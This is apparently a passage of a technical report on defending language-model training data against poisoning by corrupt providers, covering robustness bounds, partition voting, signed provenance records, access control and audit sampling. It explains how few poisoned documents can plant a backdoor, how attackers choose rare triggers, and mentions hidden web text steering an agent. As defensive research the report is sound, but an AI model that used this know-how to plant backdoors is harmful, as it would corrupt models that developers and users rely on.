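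Because most providers are honest, any provider that passes this test must be close to at least one honest provider. An attacker can therefore deliver very different data and lose the whole delivery, or stay close to honest data and do limited harm. As deliveries grow, chance differences between honest providers shrink, so the developer can make the test stricter. With $H$ honest providers, the error above the best achievable level shrinks roughly as

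$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{Hm}}+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m}$$

Collecting a hundred times as much data from each provider cuts the error caused by corrupt providers to a tenth. Recruiting more providers does not have the same effect, because if a fixed share of them is corrupt and each delivers a fixed number of samples, the error cannot fall to zero however many providers there are. This favours a few firms with large deliveries over thousands of contractors who each write fifty samples, at least if the developer compares individual contractors.

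The stronger guarantee depends on knowing which provider sent each sample. Konstantinov and colleagues also considered a developer who receives the same deliveries but merges them before training. For some data distributions, an attacker can then push the error above $\alpha/(8(1-\alpha))$ with a probability of more than 5%. If one provider in ten is corrupt, this bound is about 1.4%, and larger deliveries don't reduce it. A developer whose cleaning programs discard the provider's name therefore loses the stronger guarantee.

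Each sample must also be attributed to the provider that supplied it. Someone who gets in through a misconfigured entry point may be able to file samples under an honest provider's name. If an access key with overly broad permissions lets one provider overwrite the deliveries of several others, those providers count as corrupt too.

A majority of names is not enough if one attacker controls several of them. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) note in *FLCert* that an attacker with a powerful computer can simulate many fake smartphones in a system that learns from phones. Commercial contracts make it harder to fake providers, but software shared by several providers remains a common weak point.

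The proof also assumes that the developer can search all candidate models for the largest disagreement, and Konstantinov and colleagues leave aside how much computation this takes. Nobody could search every possible setting of a large language model's parameters. A developer could compare providers on a limited set of models, but the guarantee would not cover differences that appear only on other models.

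### Letting separate models vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) avoids this search by splitting the data into many separate parts and training one model on each. A fixed rule assigns each sample to a part based only on that sample's content, and the models vote on every answer. Adding or removing a sample changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Altering a sample counts as removing the old version and adding a new one, so it can change at most two votes.

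This is a poor defence against a corrupt provider if the rule scatters the provider's samples across all the parts, because a few hundred poisoned samples could then reach every model. Cao and colleagues instead assign all of a provider's samples to the same model, so the provider can change only one vote no matter how many samples it poisons.

Suppose 51 models vote 38 to 13 that a script is unsafe. Each corrupt provider can at most move one vote from the winning answer to the other, which narrows the gap by two. Leaving aside the rule for ties, the number of corrupt providers that an answer can survive is

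$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor=\left\lfloor\frac{38-13}{2}\right\rfloor=12$$

where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the votes for the top two answers. After 12 changes the vote is 26 to 25, and the answer stands. A thirteenth change would reverse it. The developer doesn't need to know which 12 providers are corrupt or what they did.

The guarantee also applies if the attack has already happened. If 12 or fewer of the providers behind the 38-to-13 vote are corrupt, the answer would have been the same had they supplied honest data. That answer could still be wrong, because the guarantee covers only the attacker's influence, not the models' ordinary mistakes.

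Cao and colleagues tested the approach on handwritten digits, with the training images split evenly among 1,000 simulated providers. With 500 models voting and 100 of the providers corrupt, they could guarantee a correct answer on 81% of the test images against any attack.

Handwritten digits are easy to learn from a small amount of data. Levine and Feizi's results, which partition by sample, show what happens on harder tasks:

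| Task | Number of models | Average accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote | Added or removed images that at least half of answers survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| Small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
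| Traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With more models, an attacker has to change more votes, but each model learns from less data. On the photographs and traffic signs, adding models made each one so inaccurate that the guarantee weakened. A better design might not avoid this trade-off. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), partition voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence if the conjecture is true and the models learn from data as efficiently as possible.

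Accuracy falls much less when a provider supplies only labels for material that the developer already holds, because every model can then learn from all the inputs and only the labels have to be divided. With this method, 50 models reached 90.9% accuracy on the small photographs. With 1,000 models, accuracy was 89.0%, and at least half of the answers survived 392 changed labels. The method could suit work such as preference selection, if the developer produces the answers itself and pays outsiders only to choose between them. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) extends the approach by using information from inside the models to calculate how much damage changed labels could do.

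### Honest providers that do different work

Konstantinov and colleagues' method assumes that honest providers deliver similar data, but developers often hire providers because their data is different. If one firm writes medical answers and the rest write code, the medical firm will look like an outlier, and the method may discard the only medical data the developer has.

*Do Outliers Ruin Collaboration?* (Qiao, 2018) proves that a single corrupt provider can defeat any method that must produce one shared model that works for every honest provider. Suppose that only two of 100 providers supply database scripts, and one labels a certain script safe while the other labels it unsafe. The other 98 are honest, but their data contains nothing about databases, so it can't show which label is correct. The developer sees the same data whichever of the two is lying, and no number of further samples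 would resolve the disagreement.

Qiao also gives a method that works if each provider can have its own model, but the method takes exponential time because it tries every possible set of honest providers. Separate models would also be of little use to a developer that wants to sell one general assistant.

Smaller differences between providers do less damage. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, studied the simpler task of estimating how often each of several outcomes occurs. Honest sources could differ from the true frequencies by up to $\delta$. In the worst case, the best achievable error is then roughly

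$$\delta+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt m}$$

Larger deliveries shrink the second term but leave $\delta$. Adding more sources, even infinitely many, removes neither term.

Differences can also lower the number of corrupt providers that a method can tolerate. In Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues' *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023), each provider proposes a change to the shared model based on its own data, and a server combines the proposals. A developer with a central repository could calculate the same proposals itself, provided it had kept the provider labels. If $B$ measures how quickly honest proposals diverge as the model moves away from its best settings, no method can give a useful guarantee unless

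$$\alpha<\frac{1}{2+B^2}$$

With 51 providers, the limit is 25 corrupt ones when $B=0$, 16 when $B=1$ and 8 when $B=2$. Even within this limit, some error remains if honest providers still disagree at the best settings.

The voting guarantee holds no matter how much the providers differ, but the vote may be of little use. A model trained only on medical answers is close to guessing on a question about databases. Several dozen such votes could outweigh the few from models trained on the subject.

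A developer could instead hire several providers for each speciality and compare them only with each other. It would then need an honest majority in every group. With three providers per speciality, an attacker could control the medical data by compromising just two medical providers, even if the developer had 100 providers in all.

### Rare triggers and average error

Even with similar providers, a guarantee about average error does little to rule out a backdoor. Kearns and Li measure error on the kinds of input the model normally receives. They point out that a model can "ignore" very unlikely examples because these add almost nothing to the total error. That is reasonable when errors are accidental, but a backdoor attacker deliberately chooses a trigger that almost never occurs. If one request in a billion contains the trigger, a backdoor that works every time raises the average error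 by at most one in a billion.

The comparison of providers has the same weakness. In the earlier example of a provider that supplies 0.1% of the corpus for a 13-billion-parameter model, the delivery contains about 155,000 documents. Replacing 250 of them changes any model's average error on that delivery by at most

$$\frac{250}{155{,}000}\approx 0.16\%$$

Chance alone makes honest deliveries of this size differ by roughly $1/\sqrt{155{,}000}$, or 0.25%, ignoring constants. A filter that tolerates this variation would probably let the poisoned delivery through. Larger deliveries improve the guarantee on average error, but they also make the backdoor harder to find if the attacker still needs only about 250 documents. With 100 times as many documents, the poisoned share falls to a hundredth of its previous value, while the chance variation falls only to a tenth.

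Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, explain why a small fixed number of samples can be enough. They consider models with more input features than the honest data uses. An attacker can place the trigger in an unused feature. Honest samples give the model no information about that feature, so it can learn the attacker's rule there without making any more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Manoj and Blum proved that the attack works with a number of poisoned samples on the order of

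$$\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}}$$

where $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the models are, $\delta$ is now the chance that the whole attack fails, and $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ is the share of triggered inputs on which the finished backdoor may fail. The amount of clean data does not appear in the formula. Souly's team later found much the same pattern in language models, although the theorem covers only simpler models that sort inputs into two classes.

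Manoj and Blum also identify learning problems in which a backdoor cannot succeed because the models have no spare capacity to memorise it. This is unlikely to protect large language models, which can memorise a great deal. Manoj and Blum show that, under further assumptions, learning a model without the backdoor is about as hard as finding and removing the poisoned samples.

Other theorists have studied an attacker who wants the model to fail on one chosen input. For a single pool of data in which a fraction $\eta$ of the samples is poisoned, *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning* (2022) shows that the best guaranteed error is proportional to $\eta d$ when some model in the class fits the honest data perfectly. Here $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the class is. When no model fits perfectly, *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) shows that the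 unavoidable extra error is around $\sqrt{d\eta}$. If one sample in 100,000 is poisoned and $d$ is 1,000, these come to about 1% and 10%, ignoring constants. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of parameters, so at the same poisoning rate, both figures for a model with billions of parameters would be far above 100% and guarantee nothing.

An attacker who controls whole providers can also target a single input. *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) proves that an attacker with $k$ of $n$ providers can always raise the error on a chosen input by an amount proportional to $k/n$, even with correctly labelled samples. This is consistent with Konstantinov and colleagues' result because the attack works by increasing existing uncertainty. If training on honest data would almost always produce the right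 answer for that input, the guaranteed increase in error is very small. The proof also holds when honest providers have different data distributions.

Voting handles triggers better than the other methods because the developer can calculate the guarantee separately for each input. Models trained on honest providers' data have never learned to associate the trigger with anything. If they still vote 38 to 13 for the right answer when a request contains the trigger, 12 corrupt providers cannot change the result. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) adds the condition that the trigger must not also cause models trained without poison to give wrong answers. Some phrases might do that, such as an instruction that agents already tend to follow.

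### Extending the vote to language models

These voting methods choose from a short list of answers, while a language model writes one token at a time from a vocabulary of about 50,000. Changing one token also affects everything after it. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) therefore offers two kinds of guarantee. "Stability" means that the attacker cannot change any token in a passage. "Validity" means that the attacker cannot make the models produce a particular harmful output, but it allows harmless changes in wording.

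The test of validity used an agent that chooses which software tool to call. Five hundred copies of a model with one billion parameters each trained on a separate share of 50,000 examples, then voted on which tool to call. The vote picked the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. For the median test case, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent call a different tool. That is close to the maximum that 500 votes could guarantee. Training took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but each response took 150 seconds on the same hardware, up from 0.3 seconds. Running the copies in parallel would remove the delay but require many more processors.

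Stability was much harder to guarantee for open-ended text. With ordinary voting among 20 models trained on preference data, the passage guaranteed to stay the same was about six tokens long if one sample was changed, and less than one token on average if nine were changed. A more elaborate voting method at least roughly doubled the length for nine changed samples, but it was still less than two tokens.

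The vote may help in practice even when it offers no guarantee. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data, far more than their guarantees cover. In the worst case for a single model, the attack success rate was 48.9%, and the vote reduced it to 5.7%. An attacker who knew about the vote might succeed more often.

These guarantees are based on the number of poisoned samples, so they would need changes to cover corrupt providers. A provider that supplied 5% of the tool-calling data would have 2,500 examples, enough to reach nearly all 500 models if the developer divided the examples at random. If the developer instead gave each of 20 equal providers its own 25 models, nine corrupt providers would control 225 votes. The correct answer would still win if nearly all the other models gave it. But models trained on separate providers' data would probably agree less often, particularly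 if the providers had different specialities.

All 500 copies also started from the same pretrained model. If its pretraining data contained a backdoor, every copy could inherit it, and they might all vote for the attacker's answer. To protect pretraining as well, a developer would have to train each model from scratch on different providers' text. Ten trillion tokens divided among 51 models would give each about 196 billion. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with roughly 10 billion parameters, so the developer would have 51 fairly small models instead of one large one.

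## Prototypes and practice of provenance records and access control

Comparing providers, or letting separately trained models vote, works only if the developer knows which provider supplied each sample. An intruder who can alter a sample may also be able to alter the provider's name in its record. Provenance records can make both kinds of tampering detectable, and access control can prevent some of it. Researchers have built and timed several provenance systems but have seldom tried to defeat them. Formal tests of access control are even rarer, so the evidence for it comes mainly from cloud companies' documentation and from incidents in which a restriction held or was missing.

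### From a delivered file to a public record

Suppose the provider of database scripts is sending a file of 10,000 examples. Before sending it, the provider calculates a cryptographic hash of the file, which is always 32 bytes long with SHA-256, a common method. The developer repeats the calculation when the file arrives, and a different result means that the file changed on the way. This catches accidents better than attacks, since someone who can replace the file can often replace a hash sent with it.

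The provider therefore signs the hash with a private key, and the developer checks the signature with the matching public key. Without the private key, someone who intercepts the file can't produce a valid signature for an altered version. The signature can also cover a claim that a named party or machine performed a given step on the file, which makes it an attestation. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) describes the layout that software developers use for attestations, which lists the files concerned, the type of claim and the claim itself. For training data, the claim could include the hash of the instructions that contractors followed. If an outsider changed those instructions for a week and then restored them, as some of Scale AI's open documents might have allowed, that week's samples would have a different instruction hash from the rest.

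A provider has to protect a private key for as long as anyone trusts it. Sigstore, a signing service for software, makes this easier by tying short-lived keys to existing identities, such as a work login. It also records each signature in a public log, which a provider can check for signatures it did not make.

One hash for the whole file shows that something changed, but not which of the 10,000 examples. A Merkle tree solves this by hashing each sample separately and then combining the hashes in pairs. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, a paper on models that recognise vehicles by sound, includes the label as well as the recording. In simplified notation, the hash for sample $i$ is

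$$\ell_i=\text{SHA-256}(\text{id}_i \,\|\, y_i \,\|\, h_i)$$

where $y_i$ is the label, $h_i$ is the hash of the sample's files and $\|$ means joining the items end to end. With four samples, the top hash, or root, is

$$r=H\bigl(H(\ell_1\|\ell_2)\,\|\,H(\ell_3\|\ell_4)\bigr)$$

where $H$ is the hash function. Changing any sample or label changes the root. To prove that sample 3 belongs, the developer supplies $\ell_4$ and $H(\ell_1\|\ell_2)$. Anyone who has sample 3 can combine its hash with these two and see whether the result equals the root.

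Four samples need two hashes, and each doubling of the dataset adds one more. For a billion samples,

$$\lceil \log_2 10^9 \rceil = 30, \qquad 30 \times 32 \text{ bytes} = 960 \text{ bytes}$$

so the proof is shorter than most emails, and the person checking it doesn't need the other 999,999,999 samples. A developer that keeps the whole tree, about 64 gigabytes in this case, can also find an altered sample quickly. It compares the old tree with a new one from the top and follows the mismatch down through 30 levels. The tree has to keep the samples in the same order for this to work.

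Finally, the developer signs the root and publishes it in an append-only log, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones unnoticed. An intruder who later alters the repository could build a new tree with a new root, but the old root would remain in the log. Before each training run, the training program recalculates the root and stops if the result doesn't match the root in the log.

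### What the prototypes have measured

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that applies these steps to a whole training pipeline. A helper program runs beside each stage and hashes the stage's inputs and outputs. The stage runs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the processor that the machine's administrator can't easily alter and that can prove which software it is running. When the stage finishes, the helper signs a record of the hashes and the software. Each record also includes hashes of the records for the stage's inputs, so an investigator can trace a finished model back to its datasets.

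Spoczynski and colleagues at Intel tested Atlas while fine-tuning two models: BERT, which processes text, and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results by relevance. Atlas added less than 8% overhead to training each model, mostly from producing the records. Reusing earlier results and running checks in parallel cut verification time by up to half. The team describes these measurements as preliminary.

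Neither case study included an attack, so the claim that Atlas detects tampering depends on reasoning about its design. For convenience, the prototype creates and verifies records in the same helper program, so an intruder who took over that program might defeat both functions. The hardware protection doesn't yet fully cover graphics processors, which do most of the computation in training a large model. The 8% figure is therefore encouraging for small fine-tuning jobs but may not apply to a large pretraining run.

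Dahme built a defence and also measured an attack. The model sorted about 9,600 street recordings into six kinds of vehicle. Changing 48 labels from truck to car made it mistake 95.7% of trucks for cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. The paper gives the size of the attack as 0.5% of the dataset, but this understates it, because the attack mislabelled roughly a quarter of the approximately 182 trucks in the training set.

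Dahme's defence has each stage of the pipeline sign its output, and the training program checks the Merkle root before loading any data. When the program was given a poisoned list of labels, it stopped with an error. Dahme doesn't report how long the checks take. A bigger problem is that the pipeline builds the Merkle tree only after preparing the data. Dahme counts a compromised labelling company among the possible attackers, but if that company changed the 48 labels before delivery, the tree would include the wrong labels and the root would still match.

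Another difficulty is that training programs shuffle their data and mix samples from different providers, while a Merkle root depends on the order of the samples. Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, use a "lattice hash", which adds up the separate hashes of all the samples $M_1,\dots,M_k$:

$$\text{LtHash}(\{M_1,\dots,M_k\})=\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(M_i) \bmod q$$

Here $h$ is a hash function and $q$ is a fixed number that keeps the total from growing. The sum is the same in any order, so the program can keep a running total for each provider as it reads mixed batches. It then compares each total with the one the provider signed.

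Gan and Ghodsi hashed data and checked signatures on a graphics processor, where the data has to go anyway. With small batches, this took 13% of the time spent loading and preparing images, and 5% for text. On an ordinary processor, it took 41% and 76%. Increasing the number of providers from 1 to 128 made the checks only 15% slower. The datasets were small, with 50,000 tiny images and 40,000 short texts, but the results suggest that speed needn't prevent developers from checking data every time they use it.

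Sentry's totals are complete only after the program has read the whole dataset. By then the model has already trained on any altered sample, and the developer would have to discard the run or return to an earlier checkpoint. Checking a Merkle root before training avoids this, but requires an extra pass through the data.

*Attestream* (Oda, 2026) records dataset deliveries on a blockchain, a shared log that no single party controls. The provider registers a hash of the dataset. When a customer receives its copy, both parties sign a record of that copy's hash, so neither can later deny the delivery. The customer must then report each model it trains on the data, or the system suspends further deliveries. In 100 test rounds, recording the preparation, the delivery, a trained model and that model's transfer to someone else cost an average of about $13 in total on the main Ethereum blockchain,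 or $0.13 on a cheaper network built on top of it. A provider that delivered daily would pay about $47 a year on the cheaper network.

Two signatures would help settle disputes after a poisoning incident. A provider could not claim that it had sent clean data if the poisoned file matched the hash both sides signed, and a developer could not blame the provider for a later change. But Oda designed Attestream to catch customers who leak data, so the provider makes small changes to each customer's copy to make leaks traceable. Each copy's hash therefore differs from the original dataset's, and two customers can't detect tampering by comparing hashes.

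These systems record which data entered a pipeline, but an outsider may also want proof that training used only that data. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that proves this mathematically without revealing the samples. Checking the final proof takes less than 0.2 seconds, but producing it takes 16.8 to 31.2 seconds for each training step. At that rate, a run of 1,000 steps would take about five to nine extra hours, unless the work were split across several machines. The method also covers only a form of fine-tuning that changes a small part of the model. *Training Witnesses* (2026) offers a check based on sampling that requires less computation and can also provide evidence that a particular item was not used.

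Such proofs are useful mainly when the developer might be dishonest, and they depend on when the developer committed to its data. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) examined several earlier schemes for certifying models and found that most either relied on the developer's training data or model being trustworthy, or did not specify when the developer would see the test data. A dishonest developer who sees the test data first can prepare training data to suit it. Recording the commitment in a dated public log would prevent this.

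Signing is better established for finished models than for training data. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that NVIDIA signs every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue, using a specification from the Open Source Security Foundation. A proposal for attestations that run from training data to a model's output is still a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body. A signature on a finished model protects users against a substituted file, but it would still be valid if the model had learned a backdoor.

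### Valid signatures on malicious files

A signature shows which key signed a file and that the file has not changed since. However, a compromised provider can sign poisoned samples, and every later signature check will succeed.

Attackers have already done the equivalent with software. SLSA (2026), a project that defines security levels for building software, describes an attack on May 11, 2026, in which 84 malicious packages appeared under the name of TanStack, a maker of web development tools. The attackers proposed a code change, which a badly configured test ran with TanStack's privileges. Their code then planted malicious files in a cache that TanStack's release program later read. These files gave the attackers control inside the release program, where they took a temporary login token from memory and used it to sign and publish the packages.

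The attestations correctly named the project, the build service and the release program, so a customer who checked them would have found nothing wrong. The token's short life didn't help either, because the attackers' code was already running when the service issued it.

SLSA recommends isolating each build so that it can't write to another build's cache or reach the signing key. A data provider could apply the same idea by keeping its signing key away from the labelling tool and the file store. It could also have experts sign each answer when they submit it. If an intruder later edited a stored answer, its signature would no longer match. Such signatures would have helped Mercor's customers check the samples they had received. They wouldn't stop a dishonest expert, or a compromised labelling tool that displayed one answer and submitted another for signing.

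A developer can check steps that a program performs, such as cleaning, by independent rebuilding, another of SLSA's suggestions. A second machine runs the same program on the same input, and a different result shows that something interfered with one of the runs. This works only if the program always gives the same output for the same input. It doesn't work for steps that rely on human judgement, because two honest contractors will often write different scripts.

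Hashes also work poorly for content that changes for legitimate reasons, such as the resized images that failed the check on CC-3M. Perceptual hashes, which tolerate small changes to an image, would keep more of the dataset, but Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could design a poisoned image to match the original's perceptual hash. For text, *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that even a minor difference in wording produces a very different hash. If a developer's own cleaning program removes a stray space, the text will no longer match the provider's hash. The developer therefore has to sign a new record for each cleaned version, giving the hashes of the input and output and the version of the cleaning program.

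A developer who crawls a new web page has no trusted original to compare it against. The NSA guidance suggests accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, since an attacker would then have to control many sites. This would also exclude much legitimate material that appears only once.

### An intake with separate permissions

Since someone who steals a key can use it to sign bad data, the developer also has to limit what each key can do. A staged intake limits each account to a narrow set of actions. Its parts are mostly ordinary cloud settings, but no published trial has tested them all together.

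| Account | What it can do | What it can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Add new files to its own staging area | Replace or delete files, or reach other providers' areas or the repository |
| Checking program | Read staged files and sign a result | Change staged files or write to the repository |
| Promotion program | Copy approved files into the repository as new entries | Change or delete existing entries |
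| Training program | Read one named snapshot | Write to staging, the repository or the snapshot |

On Amazon's S3, ordinary upload permission also allows overwriting, so a developer who wants a provider only to add files needs a further restriction. AWS's *Amazon S3 now supports enforcement of conditional write operations* (2024) announced a setting that makes S3 check whether a file already exists before accepting an upload. According to AWS's *Enforce conditional writes on Amazon S3 buckets*, the developer applies it through a bucket policy, which only the bucket's owner can set. A provider with only upload permission therefore can't turn it off.

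The provider must not have permission to delete files either, because it could then delete a file and upload a different one under the same name. According to AWS, S3 lets a deleted file's name be used again in a bucket that keeps old versions. An intruder could also guess the name of the next day's delivery and use it first. The genuine upload would then fail with an error, and the developer should investigate the error rather than simply retry the upload.

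If files arrive through a web interface, the program behind it should choose each file's storage name and keep the sender's filename only as a note. A filename beginning with "../" then has no effect on where the file goes. The program should also be able to write only to staging, in case the path check contains a mistake. Either measure would have blocked the overwrite that Mitiga described.

#### What short-lived keys can and can't do

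The provider's key should expire soon after it is issued, perhaps within an hour, and work only from the provider's known network addresses. These limits help against someone who finds an old key in public code or steals one to use elsewhere. Microsoft's exposed storage link, which was valid until 2051, had neither protection in practice.

A key that expires after an hour still gives an attacker enough time to upload the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment. An intruder on the provider's machine can also pass the network check and request a new key whenever the old one expires. Short-lived keys therefore limit how long a stolen key works, but they don't remove an intruder who is still inside the provider.

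A key's permissions often matter more than its lifetime. Cursor's key still worked for the thief, but it was read-only, so the thief could not use it to change the shared training traces. A provider that delivers data needs write access, so the nearest equivalent is a key that can only add files.

#### Checking, promotion and snapshots

A separate checking program verifies the provider's signature, recalculates the hashes and inspects the content. It then signs a result that includes the hash it checked, and the promotion program copies the file only if its hash still matches. *Reusing Assurance Evidence in AI Pipelines* (2026) applies this principle to AI pipelines more generally. Its records tie each result to the hashes of the inputs and to the policy in force, and only an authorised program can sign them. If the developer changes its cleaning rules, a result under the old rules should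 no longer be enough for promotion.

It is safer to use separate accounts for checking and promotion. The checking program has to open files from outsiders, and a malicious file might exploit a fault in it. With separate accounts, an intruder who takes over the checking program still can't write directly to the repository. The developer should also start a fresh copy of the program for each delivery and keep its signing key elsewhere. Otherwise, code in one malicious file could influence later checks or sign the file's approval, much as the attackers' code did at TanStack.

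The repository keeps every version of every file for a fixed period. Training reads a pinned snapshot, which the developer identifies by its Merkle root instead of a label such as "latest". The program that builds the snapshot includes only files with a valid promotion record, so a file that an intruder puts directly into the repository stays unused until someone finds it. Keeping old versions lets the developer return to an earlier dataset, as AWS's *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends.

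Developers sometimes have to delete data, for example because it is illegal to keep. The NSA prefers append-only storage but also accepts that some old material may have to be deleted. Deletion should therefore be possible, but only with the approval of two people and a permanent record of what was removed.

Two people should also approve new providers, wider permissions, changes to the cleaning rules and the choice of a snapshot for a major training run. They can't read a billion samples, but they can ask why a provider suddenly needs permission to delete data, or why someone wants to extend an access link by thirty years. The second approval has to come from a different account on a different machine, or one intruder could give both.

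Finally, the storage service records every upload, promotion and permission change in a log held in a separate account. AWS advises recording who changed training data, what they changed and when. None of the accounts in the table can edit this log, so an intruder who takes over the promotion program can't erase the evidence. The log gives investigators a reliable list of what arrived while the intruder had access, though it doesn't prevent a bad upload. Public descriptions of the Mercor and Fireworks breaches didn't include such a list.

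### Which failures get through

The following table applies this intake to the failures in the opening section. It assumes that the developer has set up every control correctly.

| Failure | Can poisoned samples reach training? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest worker | Yes, if inspection misses them | The account, signature and hashes are genuine |
| Stolen provider credential | Yes, as new samples | The thief can't alter old deliveries or write to another provider's area |
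| Compromised software at the provider | Yes, as new samples | It may be able to sign files and request fresh keys |
| Sale of the provider | Yes | The new owner can keep renewing its access |
| Bucket open to public uploads | No | A stranger's file has no valid signature or promotion record |
| Over-broad key | No | The intake gives each provider its own area and refuses overwrites |
| Upload interface without a login | No | The checking program rejects unsigned files |
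| File name that leads outside staging | No | The program chooses the name and can write only to staging |
| Expired web domain | Only if no trusted hash exists | A changed file fails the hash check |
| User feedback or an agent's recording | Yes, if inspection misses them | Outsiders are supposed to influence this data |

The intake blocks malicious uploads through most misconfigured entry points because an attacker would need to get past both the storage permissions and the signature check. If an engineer accidentally opens a staging area to the public, a stranger can upload a file but can't sign it as the provider. If two providers end up with access to the same area, each still has its own signing key, so neither can pass off a new file as the other's.

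Access control does much less against a hostile provider, because the developer has to accept the provider's files to get any use from the contract. In the earlier example, poisoning about one in 620 of a provider's documents could be enough, and restricting the provider to its own staging area doesn't change that. The developer can keep the poisoned documents out of the repository only by inspecting their content.

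Even so, the restriction limits later damage. The attacker can't rewrite samples the developer accepted before the intrusion or make the poisoned samples appear to come from someone else. If the provider reports a breach that began on March 24, the developer can set aside everything it delivered from that date on. Methods that compare providers or let models vote also still have the accurate provider names they rely on.

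A contract can partly address the sale of a data provider. The developer can require notice of a change of ownership and suspend the provider's access until two people approve it again. If the owner conceals the sale, the developer will continue to receive valid keys and signatures under the same company name.

Even a correct provenance record of an agent's actions sometimes reveals little. If hidden text on a web page makes an agent leak a customer's details, the recording program can still hash and sign every step accurately, because the attacker changed the page and not the recording.

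The administrators of the cloud account are a weak point in the design because they set the rules that restrict everyone else. An intruder with the account owner's login could permit overwriting, add a false provider or remove the need for a second approval. If the developer had published its Merkle roots in a log outside that account, it could still detect changes to earlier snapshots, but the old roots would not reveal poisoned samples that the intruder added to the next snapshot.

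## Tests of auditing and of tracing samples after a breach

A signed file from a genuine provider can still contain poisoned samples, so someone has to inspect the content, before training if possible. If the inspection misses them, the developer has to find them later, perhaps after a provider reports a break-in or a model misbehaves.

### The odds of a spot check

The simplest inspection is to have people read samples picked at random. If a share $p$ of a delivery is poisoned, the probability that $n$ inspected samples miss all of it is

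$$(1-p)^n$$

For a 95% chance of drawing at least one poisoned sample, this has to fall to 0.05, so

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}$$

The table applies this to 250 poisoned documents, the number that worked in Souly and colleagues' experiment. The smallest delivery comes from the earlier example, in which a provider supplies 0.1% of the corpus for a 13-billion-parameter model.

| Size of delivery | Inspections for a 95% chance | If reviewers recognise half of the poison they see |
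|---|---|---|
| 155,000 documents | 1,900 | 3,700 |
| 1 million | 12,000 | 24,000 |
| 1 billion | 12 million | 24 million |

At five minutes per document, one person would need about four weeks for the smallest of these audits and about 500 working years for the largest.

The last column accounts for reviewers approving some of the poisoned samples they inspect. If reviewers recognise a share $r$ of the poison they see, the probability of missing everything becomes $(1-rp)^n$, so halving $r$ doubles the number of inspections needed. A developer can estimate $r$ by slipping harmless imitations into the review queue. If reviewers flag only 10 of 100 imitations, a million-document delivery needs about 120,000 inspections. This estimate of $r$ may be too high, because real attackers may write samples that are harder to recognise than the imitations.

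A delivery can also pass an audit and still contain thousands of poisoned samples. If perfect reviewers read 1,000 samples and find nothing, the developer can be 95% confident that less than about 0.3% of the delivery is poisoned. A delivery of a million samples could still include about 3,000 poisoned ones, twelve times the 250 that Souly's team used.

Sampling separately by provider, project and date helps, though it doesn't reduce the total number of inspections if every group is equally suspect. Suppose a million samples arrived in 100 daily deliveries of 10,000, and all 250 poisoned ones came on the same day. They make up 2.5% of that day's delivery, so about 120 inspections would probably find one. Checking 120 samples from each of the 100 days still takes 12,000 inspections. The developer saves work when there is a reason to check some groups first, such as a new provider, a change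 of owner or a week when a key was exposed. Separate sampling also guarantees that reviewers see something from a small provider, which a random draw from the whole repository could easily miss.

### Letting a program read everything

A program can check every sample in a delivery, so it doesn't rely on a random selection happening to include a poisoned one, but it also raises false alarms. If a filter catches 90% of poisoned samples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones, then in a million samples with 250 poisoned, it would flag 225 poisoned samples and about 10,000 clean ones. That is still a great help, because a reviewer who reads flagged samples at random needs to read only about 135 to have a 95% chance of finding a poisoned one. But most of the filters that *Malice in Agentland* tested on agents' recordings performed far worse than this.

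Outlier checks, which look for samples that differ from the rest, would catch the random tokens in Souly's documents. They are much less likely to catch a competent database script with one bad line. Duplicate checks are more promising if they look for repeated phrases instead of repeated documents. Many backdoors need the same trigger in every poisoned sample, so a program could list phrases that occur hundreds of times in one provider's work and hardly ever in anyone else's. Honest work would also contain some of these phrases, because projects reuse templates and product names. An attacker could also use a common phrase as the trigger, or a topic or writing style that has no fixed wording.

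#### A statistical test with a guarantee

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) offers a more formal comparison for labelled data. It requires a dataset known to be clean and a suspect version of it. The developer trains one model on each, then runs both models on the same item.

For each possible label, the test calculates how well the label fits the item according to each model. The result is a p-value, which is roughly the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than this one does. A label with a very low p-value is implausible. The test takes the lower of the two models' p-values for each label, and then the highest result over all labels:

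$$p_\cap(x)=\max_y\,\min\bigl(p_{\text{clean}}(x,y),\,p_{\text{suspect}}(x,y)\bigr)$$

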